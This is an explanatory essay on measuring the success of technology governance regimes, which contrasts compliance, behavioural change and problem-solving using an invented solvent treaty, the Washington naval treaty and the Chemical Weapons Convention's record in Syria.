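# Measuring whether a technology governance regime succeeded

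## What is being judged, and by which yardstick

A technology governance regime is a set of rules, together with the bodies that run it, meant to limit the harm a technology does. Examples include the treaties on ozone-destroying chemicals, nuclear weapons and biological weapons, the rules on genetic engineering, and the newer rules for advanced AI. Asking whether such a regime succeeded can mean asking whether its members obeyed it, whether it changed what they did, or whether the problem got smaller. The answers often differ. Most of the tools for separating these questions come from political scientists who, from the 1990s on, tried to measure the effects of environmental treaties.

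An invented treaty illustrates the disagreement. Ten countries around an enclosed sea make computer chips with a solvent that washes into the water and kills fish. Together they release 1,000 tonnes a year. They sign a treaty that requires each country to cut its releases by 10% within ten years, which would reduce the total to 900 tonnes. But chipmakers in all ten countries have already begun switching to a cheaper process, and that switch alone would cut each country's releases by 20%. Ten years later the total is 800 tonnes a year, while biologists think the fish can tolerate only 200.

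All ten countries comfortably met the target. But the treaty had no effect, because releases would have fallen to 800 tonnes without it. The sea still receives four times as much solvent as the fish can tolerate. A minister could nevertheless truthfully announce full compliance and a 20% cut in pollution.

### Regimes and the chain of their effects

*The Study of International Regimes* (Levy, Young and Zürn, 1995) defines regimes as social institutions made up of agreed principles, norms, rules, procedures and programmes that govern how actors deal with one another in a particular area. A regime in this sense need not rest on a treaty. An international organisation may run it, but the regime also includes the rules and the unwritten understandings around them. *The effect of international environmental institutions* (Bernauer, 1995) uses a narrower definition, which covers only what states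 deliberately set up through explicit international agreements. A moratorium that scientists impose on themselves therefore counts as a regime only under the wider definition.

The definition of a regime can also bias the verdict before anything is measured. Levy and colleagues distinguish "dead letter" regimes, whose written rules do not shape what the parties expect of one another, from "classic" regimes, where explicit rules exist and most parties act consistently with them. An evaluator who studies only classic regimes excludes the worst failures from the start. Levy and colleagues also warn that it is circular to identify a regime by the behaviour it is supposed to produce and then use the regime to explain that behaviour.

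A regime's effects come in three stages, each leading to the next. The output is the rules the regime produces, here the 10% cut and any national regulations that put it into force. The outcome is the conduct that follows, here what the chip factories release. The impact is the resulting state of the world, here the condition of the water and the fish. Helm and Sprinz (2000) point out in *Measuring the Effectiveness of International Environmental Regimes* that a regime can produce many rules and still miss its intended impact, because the rules do not work or because members ignore them.

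People ultimately care about impact, but it is the hardest of the three to measure. Reliable data are often missing, and effects can take a long time to appear. The ozone layer takes decades to recover after emissions stop, and much of the harm from greenhouse gases comes long after they are emitted. Helm and Sprinz therefore measure something in between, the cut in emissions, which follows fairly directly from the rules and has a known connection to the damage. This is a sensible compromise so long as the connection holds. In an earlier article, *The Effect of Global Environmental Regimes*, Sprinz and Helm (1999) insisted on separating the problem from the instrument used against it. For climate change, the problem is vulnerability to a changed environment. The instruments include cutting emissions and adaptation, and using either one vigorously does not by itself solve the problem.

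### Three yardsticks

A yardstick is the standard by which someone judges a regime. Three are in common use.

Compliance is the match between what a party does and what the rules require, whatever the reason for the match. It compares an outcome (the party's behaviour) with an output (the rules). Behavioural change is the difference between what actors did and what they would have done without the regime, so it compares an observed outcome with an unobserved one. Problem-solving is how much the harm or risk that prompted the regime has decreased, which is an impact.

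| Yardstick | Comparison | Place on the chain | The solvent treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance | Conduct against the rules | Outcome against output | Pass: 10 of 10 countries met the target |
| Behavioural change | Conduct against conduct in a world without the regime | Outcome | Fail: 800 tonnes either way |
| Problem-solving | The state of the world against the original harm | Impact | Fail: 800 tonnes a year where the fish tolerate 200 |

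Levy and colleagues see a drawback in each measure. Compliance is the easiest to measure but is a poor guide to whether the problem is shrinking. Behaviour can be observed, but a researcher who concentrates on it can overlook the regime's purpose. Problem-solving matters most, but a problem serious enough to prompt a regime also prompts people to tackle it in other ways, so a regime that seems to have solved it may have contributed little.

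Behaviour can also change for the worse. Bernauer relays how the International Whaling Commission set a global catch quota but no national ones. Each national industry therefore had reason to take as much of the shared quota as it could, and built up a large fleet that was profitable only if it killed whales faster than the stocks could recover. The regime plainly changed behaviour, so anyone using the second yardstick has to record the direction of the change as well as its size.

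The gap between compliance and behavioural change also appears in real data. *The Effectiveness of International Environmental Regimes* (Breitmeier, Underdal and Young, 2011) reports on a database in which experts coded the effects of 23 environmental regimes. It contains 80 instances of states meeting or exceeding what a regime required, and in 52 of them the coders thought the regime had a large causal impact on what the state did. In the other 28, the states complied but the regime deserved less of the credit, perhaps none. These are only expert judgements, but they suggest that the solvent treaty is not an isolated case.

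A regime can do well on all three of these yardsticks and still be wasteful or unfair. Bernauer describes an international scheme to pay for cutting salt pollution of the Rhine at a potash mine in France. The scheme was efficient on paper, but the cost of negotiating and running it used up nearly all the savings. By his account, nobody had yet managed to judge a regime on changed behaviour, problem-solving, efficiency and fairness all at once, and he expected any attempt to fail because the task is too complex.

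### Whether a regime matters, and whether the problem is solved

The Norwegian political scientist Arild Underdal divided evaluation into three questions that later researchers have mostly kept: what object is being evaluated, against which standard, and what measurements are used to score the object against that standard. Underdal (1992), in *The Concept of Regime 'Effectiveness'*, argued that researchers had spent enough time on how regimes form and should look at whether they work. For the solvent treaty, the object might be annual releases by the ten members, the standard might be what they would have released without the treaty, and the measurement might be a survey of factories plus an estimate of how fast the cheaper process would have spread anyway. A different answer to any of the three questions can change the score.

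*The Oslo-Potsdam Solution to Measuring Regime Effectiveness* (Hovi, Sprinz and Underdal, 2003) describes two standards that Underdal proposed. The first compares what actually happened with what would have happened without the regime, to test whether the regime matters. The second compares what happened with the best result anyone could have achieved, to test whether the regime has solved the problem.

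The two yardsticks are easy to confuse. Suppose there had been no cheaper process, and the ten countries would have been releasing 1,500 tonnes by year ten without the treaty. 800 tonnes would then be a large achievement, a cut of nearly half, even though the fish would still be dying. Now suppose instead that the new process alone had brought releases down to 150 tonnes. The problem would be gone, but the treaty would have had nothing to do with it. Someone who looks only at the distance still to go will call the first regime a failure and the second a success, even though only the first reduced releases.

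Levy and colleagues give a case of the first sort. In the mid-1990s the GATT, the postwar trade agreement, looked weak when judged by how slowly countries were removing trade barriers other than tariffs, but much better when compared with what trade would have been like without it. The database that Breitmeier and colleagues describe contains something close to the second sort. Where a problem improved considerably under a regime that decides by consensus, the coders rated the regime's causal impact as very strong in 26.2% of cases and significant in another 44.3%. In the remaining cases, roughly three in ten, they rated the regime's impact as less than significant even though the problem had improved considerably.

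Helm and Sprinz later joined Underdal's two comparisons in a single effectiveness score, the share of the possible improvement that the regime delivered.

### The stated goal or the original problem

Before measuring, an evaluator has to make several choices that the yardstick alone doesn't settle. The most important is probably whether to judge a regime by the goal its members wrote down or by the problem that brought them together.

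Bernauer argues for judging a regime by its goals. He considers specific rules a bad standard because states can write them so that even the worst polluters comply without changing much. Broad goals depend less on the details of the regime. Evaluators who use them also don't have to wait for scientists to agree or guess what would have happened without the regime. For example, the Rhine salt agreement aimed to end the damage that salt did to Dutch farmers and waterworks, and evaluators can check whether it did by tracking the salt concentration.

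The parties to a regime write its goals as well as its rules, and they have reasons to set the goals low or leave them vague. The Helsinki Protocol on sulphur emissions in Europe required a 30% cut from every participant, regardless of how much the cut would cost each country. Helm and Sprinz use it to show that a treaty's target can be far from the best policy. If the target is too weak, the regime looks effective only because the target was easy to reach. They call this an endogeneity problem, because the standard comes from the regime being evaluated. They also criticize vague goals. The UN climate convention aims to prevent "dangerous" human interference with the climate, a word that nearly every government could accept because it did not commit them to a number.

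Judging regimes by their goals also penalizes ambitious ones. By this standard, a regime that aims for a 50% cut and achieves 40% has failed, while the solvent treaty, which aimed for 10%, has succeeded. Breitmeier and colleagues found that regimes do better at attaining goals than at solving problems, so judging them by goals will tend to overstate their success.

Bernauer concedes that broad goals reduce the endogeneity problem without removing it, and Helm and Sprinz are more convincing on this point. But measuring success against the original problem is also difficult, because someone has to define that problem. International whaling rules before 1982 were supposed to protect both the whaling industry and the whale stocks, and there is no obvious way to weigh one against the other. The severity of different problems is also hard to compare, and a big change in behavior on ozone may be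 a smaller success than a small change on global warming. Knowledge of a problem also changes over time. Levy and colleagues note that the first international response to ozone depletion was grossly inadequate, and that the regime's members tightened the rules as they learned more.

### The whole regime or its parts

A regime can do one job well and another badly, and an overall verdict can hide the difference. Bernauer observes that the body that oversees chemical pollution of the Rhine had more success in setting up an early warning system for accidental spills than in cleaning up the river.

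Olav Schram Stokke built a method on this idea in his 2012 book *Disaggregating International Regimes*, which Spilker reviews in *Does Disaggregation Facilitate Our Understanding of International Regimes?* (2014). Stokke splits a regime's work into three aspects. The cognitional aspect is whether the regime builds a shared and well-founded understanding of how to deal with the problem. The regulatory aspect is whether it turns that understanding into rules that bind its members, and the behavioural aspect is whether those rules influence what members do. The evaluator compares each aspect separately with a situation in which no regime exists, and can then see where a regime broke down, for instance if its members understood the problem but could not agree on rules.

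Stokke tried the method on the Barents Sea fisheries regime, which mainly protects Northeast Arctic cod. Spilker admires the analysis but has two concerns. First, states need some common understanding of a problem before they will create a regime, so an evaluator who credits the regime with everything its members now understand will overrate it. Second, the Barents Sea regime essentially involves two countries, Norway and Russia, managing a familiar kind of problem, and it is unclear whether the method works as well for something like the Kyoto Protocol, which has 192 parties.

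Researchers who want to do statistical analysis split regimes for a different reason, to get more cases. Breitmeier and colleagues compare two projects that divided regimes by component and into periods before and after a major change. One turned 14 regimes into 44 cases, 37 of them usable for studying effectiveness. The other divided 23 regimes into 92 elements. Two experts independently coded 80 of these and a single expert coded the other 12, producing 172 sets of codes. But 172 overstates the amount of independent evidence, because the parts of one regime share members and history, and two codings of the same element describe the same case.

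### Members only, or everyone

Suppose the invented sea also had an eleventh country that never signed, and its releases rose from 100 to 400 tonnes over the ten years. The total amount going into the water would then have risen from 1,100 to 1,200 tonnes, even though the members' total fell from 1,000 to 800.

Which figure to use depends on the yardstick. A measure of compliance covers only members, since only they have accepted duties. A measure of problem-solving has to include every source, because the solvent does the same damage whoever releases it. A measure of behavioural change falls between the two, since it should also include outsiders whom the regime influenced, such as any factory that moved across a border to escape the rules.

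Evaluators can also make the opposite error. Bernauer warns that they may judge a regime a failure because overall pollution did not fall, when the regime did reduce pollution but an unregulated source, such as a tributary river, offset the reduction.

### The period: the Washington naval limits

On 6 February 1922 the United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy signed a treaty in Washington to limit their navies. The text, in Foreign Relations of the United States, *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), gives two purposes, to help maintain the general peace and to reduce the burdens of competition in armament. The treaty capped each country's total tonnage of capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) at 525,000 tons for the United States and the British Empire, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 for France and Italy. It capped aircraft carrier tonnage in a similar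 way. It limited other warships to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns each, but did not limit how many a country could build.

Whether the treaty worked depends a great deal on when one judges it. According to a 2010 history from the U.S. Naval Institute, it "seemed to work beautifully" for the first five years. Navies scrapped ships exactly as the text directed, and finance ministers cut defence budgets. There is good reason to think governments really changed their conduct, because the plans they gave up were on the record. Japan's parliament had voted for eight battleships and eight battlecruisers, and the US Congress had approved the largest naval expansion in the country's history. Even so, Winston Churchill, then in charge of Britain's finances, thought the real restraints on navies were reason and tight budgets, and that treaty limits were a pleasant extra.

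The treaty looks worse if judged in the summer of 1927, because the competition had shifted to the ships it left uncapped. In 1925 the head of the US Navy had recommended building cruisers of 10,000 tons with 8-inch guns, exactly the permitted maximum, and a conference at Geneva in 1927 broke up without agreeing on limits for such ships. The treaty looks better in 1930, when a new one signed in London extended the limits to cruisers and other auxiliary ships. The system ended after the Japanese delegates walked out of the next round of talks on 15 January 1936. The same U.S. Naval Institute article cites the historian Stephen Pelz for the view that this failure began the naval race that ended at Pearl Harbor. Judged in December 1941 against its first stated purpose, the treaty failed completely.

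An evaluator of the five-power treaty also has to choose which agreements and countries to include. The same conference produced a four-power pact that replaced the alliance between Britain and Japan, and a nine-power agreement on China. By the mid-1930s Japan had invaded Manchuria, which has to count in an evaluation of the whole Washington settlement but not in one of ship tonnage alone. Some naval powers were also outside the treaty. *Britain, America and the Search for Comprehensive Naval Limitation 1927-1936* (Hall, 1982) names Germany, which had not signed in 1922, along with Japan among the later threats to naval limitation.

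The U.S. Naval Institute reports that historians' verdicts have varied wildly, but that most now agree the limits improved relations for a time and saved money. That seems fair. The war of 1941 counts heavily against the hope of general peace, but it did not undo the savings of the 1920s, and judging the limits only by how things stood at the end would leave those savings out.

*Dealing with the temporal domain of regime effectiveness* (Grundig, 2012) turns this into a general criticism of the scores that Underdal, Helm and Sprinz developed. Grundig says in a note that the scores are fine as a snapshot, but that treating the snapshot as the regime's effect over time introduces the bias. Grundig proposes a three-part remedy.

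The evaluator should first measure over the whole period in which the regime operates. Suppose two regimes each keep 400 tonnes of solvent out of the sea in year ten, compared with no regime. An evaluator who measured only that year would score them equally. But if one kept out 400 tonnes every year, while the other kept out 40 tonnes in the first year and increased that amount by 40 tonnes each year, their ten-year totals would be 4,000 and 2,200 tonnes.

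The time before the regime existed also counts. If governments spent five years negotiating the first of those treaties, the delay let through 2,000 tonnes that the finished treaty would have stopped, and an evaluator who starts counting on the day of signature misses them. Grundig allows an exception where the parties later conclude that there was no reason to act, since the delay then did no harm.

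The last part covers the effects of a regime's policies on later periods. Greenhouse gases emitted under a weak climate agreement keep doing damage long after the years under review. Grundig would count only pollution since 1992 against the climate regime, because earlier emissions are not a consequence of its policies. The weight given to later damage then depends on the rate at which the evaluator discounts the future, which economists have debated for decades.

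## Counting compliance, and what a high rate does not show

Of the three yardsticks, compliance looks most like bookkeeping, but the count depends on choices that a published figure rarely shows.

### From a list of obligations to a rate

The evaluator starts by listing what the rules require. Zaelke and Higdon, in *The Role of Compliance in the Rule of Law*, distinguish substantive obligations, such as limiting emissions, from procedural ones, such as carrying out an environmental assessment. The mix of the two greatly affects the compliance rate. Suppose the solvent treaty also required each country to file an annual report, name a contact office and attend a yearly meeting. A country that did all three but ignored the limit on its releases would meet three of its four obligations and score 75%.

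The evaluator then has to decide what counts as a breach. A country that files a report three weeks late breaks the rules, and so does one that doubles its releases, but few people would want to count the two breaches equally. Some evaluators set a tolerance and others grade breaches by seriousness, and either choice changes the compliance rate.

Most evidence about compliance comes from the parties' own reports, which are cheap to collect and cover every party, but parties rarely admit violations in them. Inspectors can check those reports, though often only at sites that a party has declared. Activity elsewhere is discovered, if at all, through satellites, defectors, journalists or a rival's spies. The Soviet biological weapons programme and Iran's breaches of its nuclear safeguards both ran for years without appearing in either government's declarations.

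Finally, the compliance rate depends on whether it is measured by country or by tonnes released. Suppose one large country around the invented sea releases 820 tonnes of solvent a year and nine small ones release 20 tonnes each. If only the large country breaks the limit, 90% of the parties comply, but they release only 18% of the solvent.

Nobody has counted compliance across international agreements as a whole, and Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On compliance*, argue that nobody could. In their view, researchers assume, rather than find, that states generally keep their agreements or that states break them whenever it benefits them. A compliance rate is therefore meaningful only for a stated set of obligations, parties and years.

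### Better inspection can make a regime look worse

Inspectors miss things. If they never accuse a party wrongly, and every breach is equally easy to find, then:

observed violation rate = true violation rate × probability of detection

Suppose 200 chip factories must obey the treaty's solvent rules. The treaty's members then triple the chance that inspectors catch a breach, and some factories that were breaking the rules start complying.

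| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Factories in breach | 40 (20%) | 24 (12%) |
| Probability of detection | 25% | 75% |
| Breaches found | 10 | 18 |
| Observed violation rate | 5% | 9% |
| Published compliance rate | 95% | 91% |

Actual violations fell by two-fifths, while the published record got worse. The better inspections may have caused the drop in violations. Zaelke and Higdon trace modern deterrence theory to the economist Gary Becker, who argued in the 1960s that potential offenders respond to both the chance of being caught and the severity of the punishment.

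An evaluator who knows the probability of detection can calculate the true breach rate by dividing the observed rate by it, but that probability is usually unknown. An observed rate of 5% is consistent with a true rate of 10% if inspectors catch half of all breaches, and with 50% if they catch one in ten. An evaluator can estimate the probability by having two teams inspect the same factories independently. If the second team finds 12 breaches and the first team found 6 of those 12, the first team probably catches about half of all breaches. This method fails when some breaches, likely the deliberate ones, are so well hidden that both teams miss them.

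### The managerial view

In the early 1990s a group of political scientists and international lawyers studied how states behaved under regulatory treaties and were encouraged by what they found. Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes were among the most prominent. The group's main critics, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, used *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (1996) to describe what they called the managerial school. According to that paper, the school held that states generally comply well, that they do so with very little enforcement, and that the remaining lapses should be managed rather than punished.

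The claim that compliance is common was not very controversial. Simmons noted in a 1998 review of the research that even some leading realists, who usually expect states to put power and interest ahead of law, would admit that compliance is fairly widespread.

The managerial school's distinctive claim, made by Chayes and Chayes, was that states seldom break treaties in deliberate defiance. They thought that more often the treaty is ambiguous, the state lacks the means to do what it promised, or social and economic changes beyond its control get in the way. A country around the solvent sea might miss its target because it has no laboratory that can measure what its factories release, and a fine would not provide one.

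The managerial school therefore recommended better ways of settling disputes, technical and financial help, and more openness about what each party is doing. Openness by itself deters some cheating, because a government that expects to be found out has less to gain from it. The school saw little use for sanctions. They are expensive, they can hurt parties that did nothing wrong, and only major powers can impose them alone, mostly on weaker states. Retaliation for a small breach can also set off a cycle that does more damage than the breach did.

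### The argument from selection

Downs and colleagues accepted most of these findings. They objected to the conclusion that treaties can therefore do without enforcement.

Downs and colleagues start from the fact that states choose which treaties to make. Governments seldom spend years negotiating rules they expect everyone to break, so the treaties available for study are disproportionately ones that states found easy to keep. They give the analogy of a school board member who counts wrong notes at concerts. She finds that orchestras that lost three-quarters of their rehearsals make no more mistakes than the others and concludes that rehearsals are useless, but those orchestras may have switched to easier music.

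She couldn't interpret the count of mistakes without knowing how hard the music was. The equivalent for a treaty is depth, which is how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done anyway. Since nobody can observe that, Downs and colleagues suggest using either the situation when the treaty was signed or the trend beforehand as a rough substitute. The choice can change the measured depth. The solvent treaty has a depth of 10% if we compare it with releases at the time of signing, but zero if we compare it with the fall that was already under way.

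Many regimes deal with a prisoners' dilemma, in which all the parties gain if everyone cooperates, but each gains more by cheating while the others cooperate. Tariffs are the standard example. The threat of punishment can sustain such a treaty only if a country would lose at least as much from the punishment as it gains by cheating. Future losses count for less than present gains, and at an interest rate of 5%, each year of delay reduces a loss to about 0.95 of its value. If cheating gains a country 10 and it loses 4 in every year of punishment, one year of punishment is worth 3.8, two years 7.4 and three years 10.8, so the other parties have to threaten three years.

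Deeper treaties need the threat of longer punishment, because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty. Downs and colleagues model two countries that each start with a tariff of 100%. An agreement to cut tariffs by 5% holds if a country that cheats faces two periods of punishment. The deepest cut that any threat can support is 37.19%, and it requires punishment that never ends. The figures depend on the two countries' assumed preferences, but the general result holds whenever the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit.

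If states are unwilling to make such threats, they will sign shallow treaties and then keep them. An observer would see high compliance and almost no enforcement, which is what the managerial school reported. The same record would appear if enforcement were unnecessary, so an observer cannot tell from the record alone which explanation is right.

Downs and colleagues therefore looked at how deep real treaties were. The 1972 interim agreement from the first US-Soviet arms talks froze the number of land-based missile launchers but let both sides add missiles on submarines. Its successor, SALT II, would have allowed the total number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50–70%. Downs and colleagues also judged the Montreal Protocol on ozone shallow, because most of the cuts in emissions came before countries ratified it. World trade rules, by contrast, became steadily more demanding, and enforcement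 grew with them. Under the GATT, a country that lost a dispute could block the ruling. The World Trade Organization, which replaced the GATT, adopts rulings unless every member objects.

Downs and colleagues also examined whether ambiguity and incapacity explained most violations. The Washington naval treaty is a useful test because, by their account, it had more compliance problems than any other arms control agreement. Ambiguity contributed, since the treaty restricted fortifications on Pacific islands without defining "fortification". But it also limited aircraft carriers converted from battlecruisers to 33,000 tons, and the American *Lexington* and *Saratoga* were closer to 36,000. A Japanese cruiser and an Italian one each exceeded their announced size by 20%. Misreading a clause does not explain an excess that large. They also cite the historian Robert Kaufman, who argues that the United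 States failed to detect most of Japan's violations, so a compliance rate calculated at the time would have been much too high.

Downs and colleagues present these cases only as counterexamples to sweeping claims. The cases show that self-interested cheating happens under serious treaties, but they are not a random sample, so they cannot show how often it happens.

### What can be said for shallow rules

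The selection argument shows that high compliance can mean shallow rules, not that it usually does. In the database that Breitmeier and colleagues describe, coders gave the regime much of the credit in most cases of compliance, which would be surprising if the rules were usually shallow.

Some deep treaties also lacked enforcement provisions. Downs and colleagues name three from the end of the Cold War, including the START treaty, which cut strategic delivery vehicles by about 30% and warheads by 40%. They reply that the Soviet political system was collapsing, so the earlier arms build-up is a poor guide to what would have happened without the treaties. This is a fair warning about baselines, but the same reasoning could explain away any deep treaty that lacked enforcement, by saying that the parties' interests must have changed.

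Not every problem is a prisoners' dilemma. When ships agree to pass each other on the same side, nobody gains by cheating, and even a demanding rule of that kind can last without penalties. Downs and colleagues concede that their argument loses its force if most important regulation is like this. They doubt that it is, but admit that nobody has a good way to count such cases, because researchers cannot directly observe how much a government values each outcome.

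A shallow rule may also be a first step. It gets governments to meet and start measuring, and they can tighten it later, as the members of the ozone regime did. Downs and colleagues accept that cooperation may begin this way, but they expect tighter rules to need more enforcement.

The rules on oil pollution from tankers support both sides. Between 1954 and 1978 they limited how much oil a ship could discharge at sea, where almost nobody was watching, and discharges ran at three to thirty times the legal limit or more. From 1978 the regime required tankers to carry separate tanks for ballast water. The tanks were expensive and reduced cargo space, yet compliance was almost perfect. An official in port can see whether a ship has the tanks, and ports could turn away or detain a ship without the right certificate, which would cost its operator about $20,000 a day. Openness contributed much to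 compliance, as the managerial school would expect, but so did the penalty. The case also shows that deeper rules need not reduce compliance if the people who write them choose requirements that inspectors can check.

According to Downs and colleagues, the members of a plan to protect the Mediterranean reached consensus by removing any meaningful restriction on dumping, and they provided no means of enforcing what was left. Pollution then increased. So an evaluator who hears a weak treaty defended as a first step should ask whether its members have since strengthened it.

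### Participation, depth and compliance together

The economist Scott Barrett has argued that participation, depth and compliance have to be judged together. Negotiators can get full compliance by asking for very little, or by admitting only countries that were already willing to comply.

In a hypothetical case, ten countries would each release 100 tonnes of solvent into the sea every year without a treaty. The tonnage a treaty prevents is the amount its members would otherwise release, multiplied by the fraction the treaty requires them to cut and by the share of that cut they deliver.

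| Treaty | Members | Required cut below the no-treaty level | Share of the cut delivered | Tonnes kept out each year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad and shallow | 10 | 5% | 100% | 50 |
| Narrow and deep | 4 | 50% | 100% | 200 |
| Broad and deep, with cheating | 10 | 50% | 60% | 300 |

The treaty with the worst compliance does six times as much good as the broad and shallow one. But cheating can still do harm. If six countries make the full cut and four make none, the six may eventually decide they are being exploited and stop. The narrow treaty has a different weakness. If chip production moved to the six countries outside it and each released 10 more tonnes as a result, the benefit would fall from 200 tonnes to 140.

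Downs and colleagues think a small membership may sometimes be worth its drawbacks, because excluding states that would often cheat lets the rest set and enforce deeper rules. They say they do not know whether regimes have to choose between depth and wide membership.

### The Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans the production, possession and use of chemical weapons. Members must declare and destroy any chemical weapons and production facilities they have, and inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) verify that they do. The United States destroyed its last declared munition on 7 July 2023. The OPCW (2023) then confirmed that every declared stockpile had been destroyed, so the compliance rate for this obligation was 100%.

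The obligation was also demanding, since members had to give up entire arsenals. But the rate covers only declared weapons, which can leave out a lot, as the case of Syria shows.

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in September 2013, weeks after a chemical attack on Ghouta, outside Damascus. According to Hindustan Times' *Watchdog chief says urgent to find remaining Assad-era chemical weapons*, US intelligence put the dead at more than 1,000, and Syria joined partly to avert American air strikes. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, according to Arab News' *Syria says it has handed over 100,000 documents to chemical weapons watchdog*. The OPCW has verified the destruction of all the declared chemicals that left the country in 2014 and all 27 declared production facilities, so a count of declared items would put Syria's compliance at 100%.

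Yet President Bashar al-Assad's forces went on using chemical weapons. In 2020, after an investigation into three March 2017 attacks, the OPCW's governing council gave Syria 90 days to declare the weapons and facilities involved. Syria did none of what the council asked, and in 2021 the OPCW's other member states suspended its voting rights.

Assad fell in December 2024, and the new government let inspectors in. OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) reports that, as of late May 2026, Syria had declared 26 locations, while the OPCW had information pointing to more than 100 others. Nineteen of the 26 problems that OPCW staff had raised about the declaration since 2014 remained open. Samples from buried barrels contained chemical warfare agents, and 75 undeclared cylinders had disappeared from a site near Aleppo. In May, inspectors also found dozens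 of undeclared bombs and rockets. Global Issues' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026) reports that some of the rockets were of the type used at Ghouta.

In June the new government added a production facility and two storage sites to the declaration. In August the OPCW verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, its first confirmed destruction of chemical munitions in Syria since 2014. Defence24's *Assad's chemical legacy* notes that the bombs were empty, so the operation removed the means of delivering an agent but no agent. The search continues, and in early November an OPCW team identified what it believes is equipment for producing or using chemical weapons, according to *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime* (Ibrahim, 2026), a report for the Syrian state news agency.

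It is very uncertain how complete Assad's original declaration was. By May, inspectors thought Syria might have needed to declare at least four more of the places they had visited. If those four were the only omissions, Syria had declared 26 locations out of 30, or 87%. If it should also have declared all 100 suspected locations, it had declared 26 out of 126, or 21%.

The number of violations found also depends on how well inspectors can detect them. In 2026, inspectors found more violations in Syria because a more cooperative government gave them more access. Someone who counted only the violations discovered each year would wrongly conclude that Syria had become a worse member.

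Each side of the academic debate explains part of this history. Assad's government hid weapons and used them, which neither ambiguity nor lack of capacity can explain. It gave up its declared stockpile under threat of bombing, but ignored a 90-day deadline backed only by the loss of voting rights. This fits the view of Downs and colleagues that deep commitments need a penalty as large as the temptation. The new government's difficulties look much more like the ones Chayes and Chayes described. According to the OPCW, the government lacks protective equipment, relevant expertise and trained staff, among other things.

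Russia, like Syria, has been accused of breaking the ban. In November 2026 the British government, in the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*, accused it of using a nerve agent in England in 2018 and riot control agents on the battlefield in Ukraine. Britain is a party to the dispute, and it was still asking the OPCW to identify independently who was responsible in Ukraine. Even if every accusation were true, the figure of 100% for declared stockpiles would not change, because it measures compliance with a different obligation.

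### When the rate becomes the target

If the governments that fund a treaty secretariat judge it by its compliance rate, the easiest way to raise the rate is to weaken the rules. If the members of the broad and deep treaty in the table replaced their 50% cut with a 5% cut, compliance would rise from 60% to 100%, but the amount of solvent kept out of the sea would fall from 300 tonnes to 50.

Negotiators can do the same thing less obviously by choosing a base year in which emissions were unusually high, adding reporting duties that everyone will meet, or writing the hard clauses so vaguely that nobody can prove a breach. A flat percentage cut, like the 30% in the Helsinki sulphur protocol, lets each government work out before it signs whether it will have to do anything. Downs and colleagues see a related habit in trade policy, where political leaders know that a domestic industry will someday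 press them for protection, so they agree on penalties high enough to prevent constant cheating but low enough to let them cheat when they need to.

Members can also relax the test for a party that has already broken the rules. Under the 2021 decision, Syria would regain its rights only after completing all the measures the council had demanded. In November 2025 the members let the council decide instead, taking into account "any progress made". Syria had completed none of those measures by late May 2026, and the council restored its rights in July. There were good reasons to reward a government that was finally cooperating, but the number of members in good standing rose partly because the test had changed.

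An evaluator can show what a compliance rate leaves out by publishing two figures beside it: the members' share of the problem, and how much more the regime requires them to cut than they would have cut anyway.

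## Estimating what would have happened without the regime

Nobody can observe what a regime's members would have done without it, so any claim that a regime changed behaviour depends on an estimate. Political scientists call this estimate the no-regime counterfactual, or NR. *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (von Stein, 2005) argues that a treaty constrains states only if, all else being equal, its members would have behaved worse had they not signed, or outsiders would have behaved better had they signed.

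Factors other than the regime always change too. Methods for dealing with this range from simple before-and-after comparisons to complex statistical analysis. The complex methods are generally stronger, although good archival research can produce a better estimate than a bad regression.

### Before and after

The simplest estimates of NR are members' conduct when the treaty was signed and the trend before then, both of which Downs and colleagues suggested for measuring depth. By the first estimate, the solvent treaty caused the whole fall to 800 tonnes, and by the second it caused none of it.

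The trend is the right choice there, but it may not continue at the same rate. A new process may spread slowly, then quickly, then stop once every factory has it. CFCs are the main ozone-destroying chemicals, and estimates of how much the world would have used without a treaty depend heavily on the growth rate the forecaster picks.

Timing can also bias the estimate. Governments often start negotiating after a bad year. Suppose annual releases vary randomly between 900 and 1,100 tonnes, and an alarming fish kill happens in a year of 1,100. The next year's figure will probably be lower with or without a treaty, so comparing the two years would overstate the treaty's effect. The opposite error occurs if factories start cutting releases during the negotiations because they expect a rule. A comparison that starts on the day of signature then includes part of the treaty's effect in the baseline.

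### Expert estimates and the minimal rewrite of history

People who know an industry well can account for things that a trend line leaves out. In a structured exercise, a researcher asks several of them the same precise question separately, requests ranges and reasons, and compares the answers. Helm and Sprinz used expert estimates to score agreements on acid rain, and Breitmeier and colleagues describe a database that also relies on expert judgement.

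Suppose five experts estimate that, without the solvent treaty, the ten countries would release 700, 800, 850, 950 and 1,000 tonnes in year ten. Actual releases are 800 tonnes, so judging by the median estimate of 850, the treaty seems to have prevented 50 tonnes. But the individual estimates imply effects ranging from 200 tonnes prevented to 100 tonnes added. Readers who see only the median would not know that the experts disagree about whether the treaty helped.

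Even if specialists agreed, they could all be wrong. They read the same books, and someone who has spent a career studying a regime may be inclined to think it mattered. Knowing the outcome also tends to make it look more inevitable than it was.

In *Counterfactual Thought Experiments in World Politics* (1996), Philip Tetlock and Aaron Belkin proposed six tests for claims about what would have happened if something had been different. A good counterfactual states exactly what changes and what follows from the change, and the steps in between are consistent with each other. It changes as little of the known history as possible. It fits both well-established theory and well-established statistical patterns. It also has further implications that someone can check against other evidence.

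The minimal rewrite of history probably matters most for judging regimes. One claim is that, without the Washington naval treaty, the United States and Japan would have built the huge fleets their legislatures had approved. A minimal rewrite removes only the treaty's signing in February 1922 and keeps everything else, including war debts and governments anxious to save money. The two countries would then probably have cancelled some of the ships anyway, as Churchill's remark about tight budgets suggests. Using the approved plans as the no-regime outcome (NR) removes the budget pressure along with the treaty, so the resulting estimate of the treaty's effect is closer to an upper limit than to a best guess.

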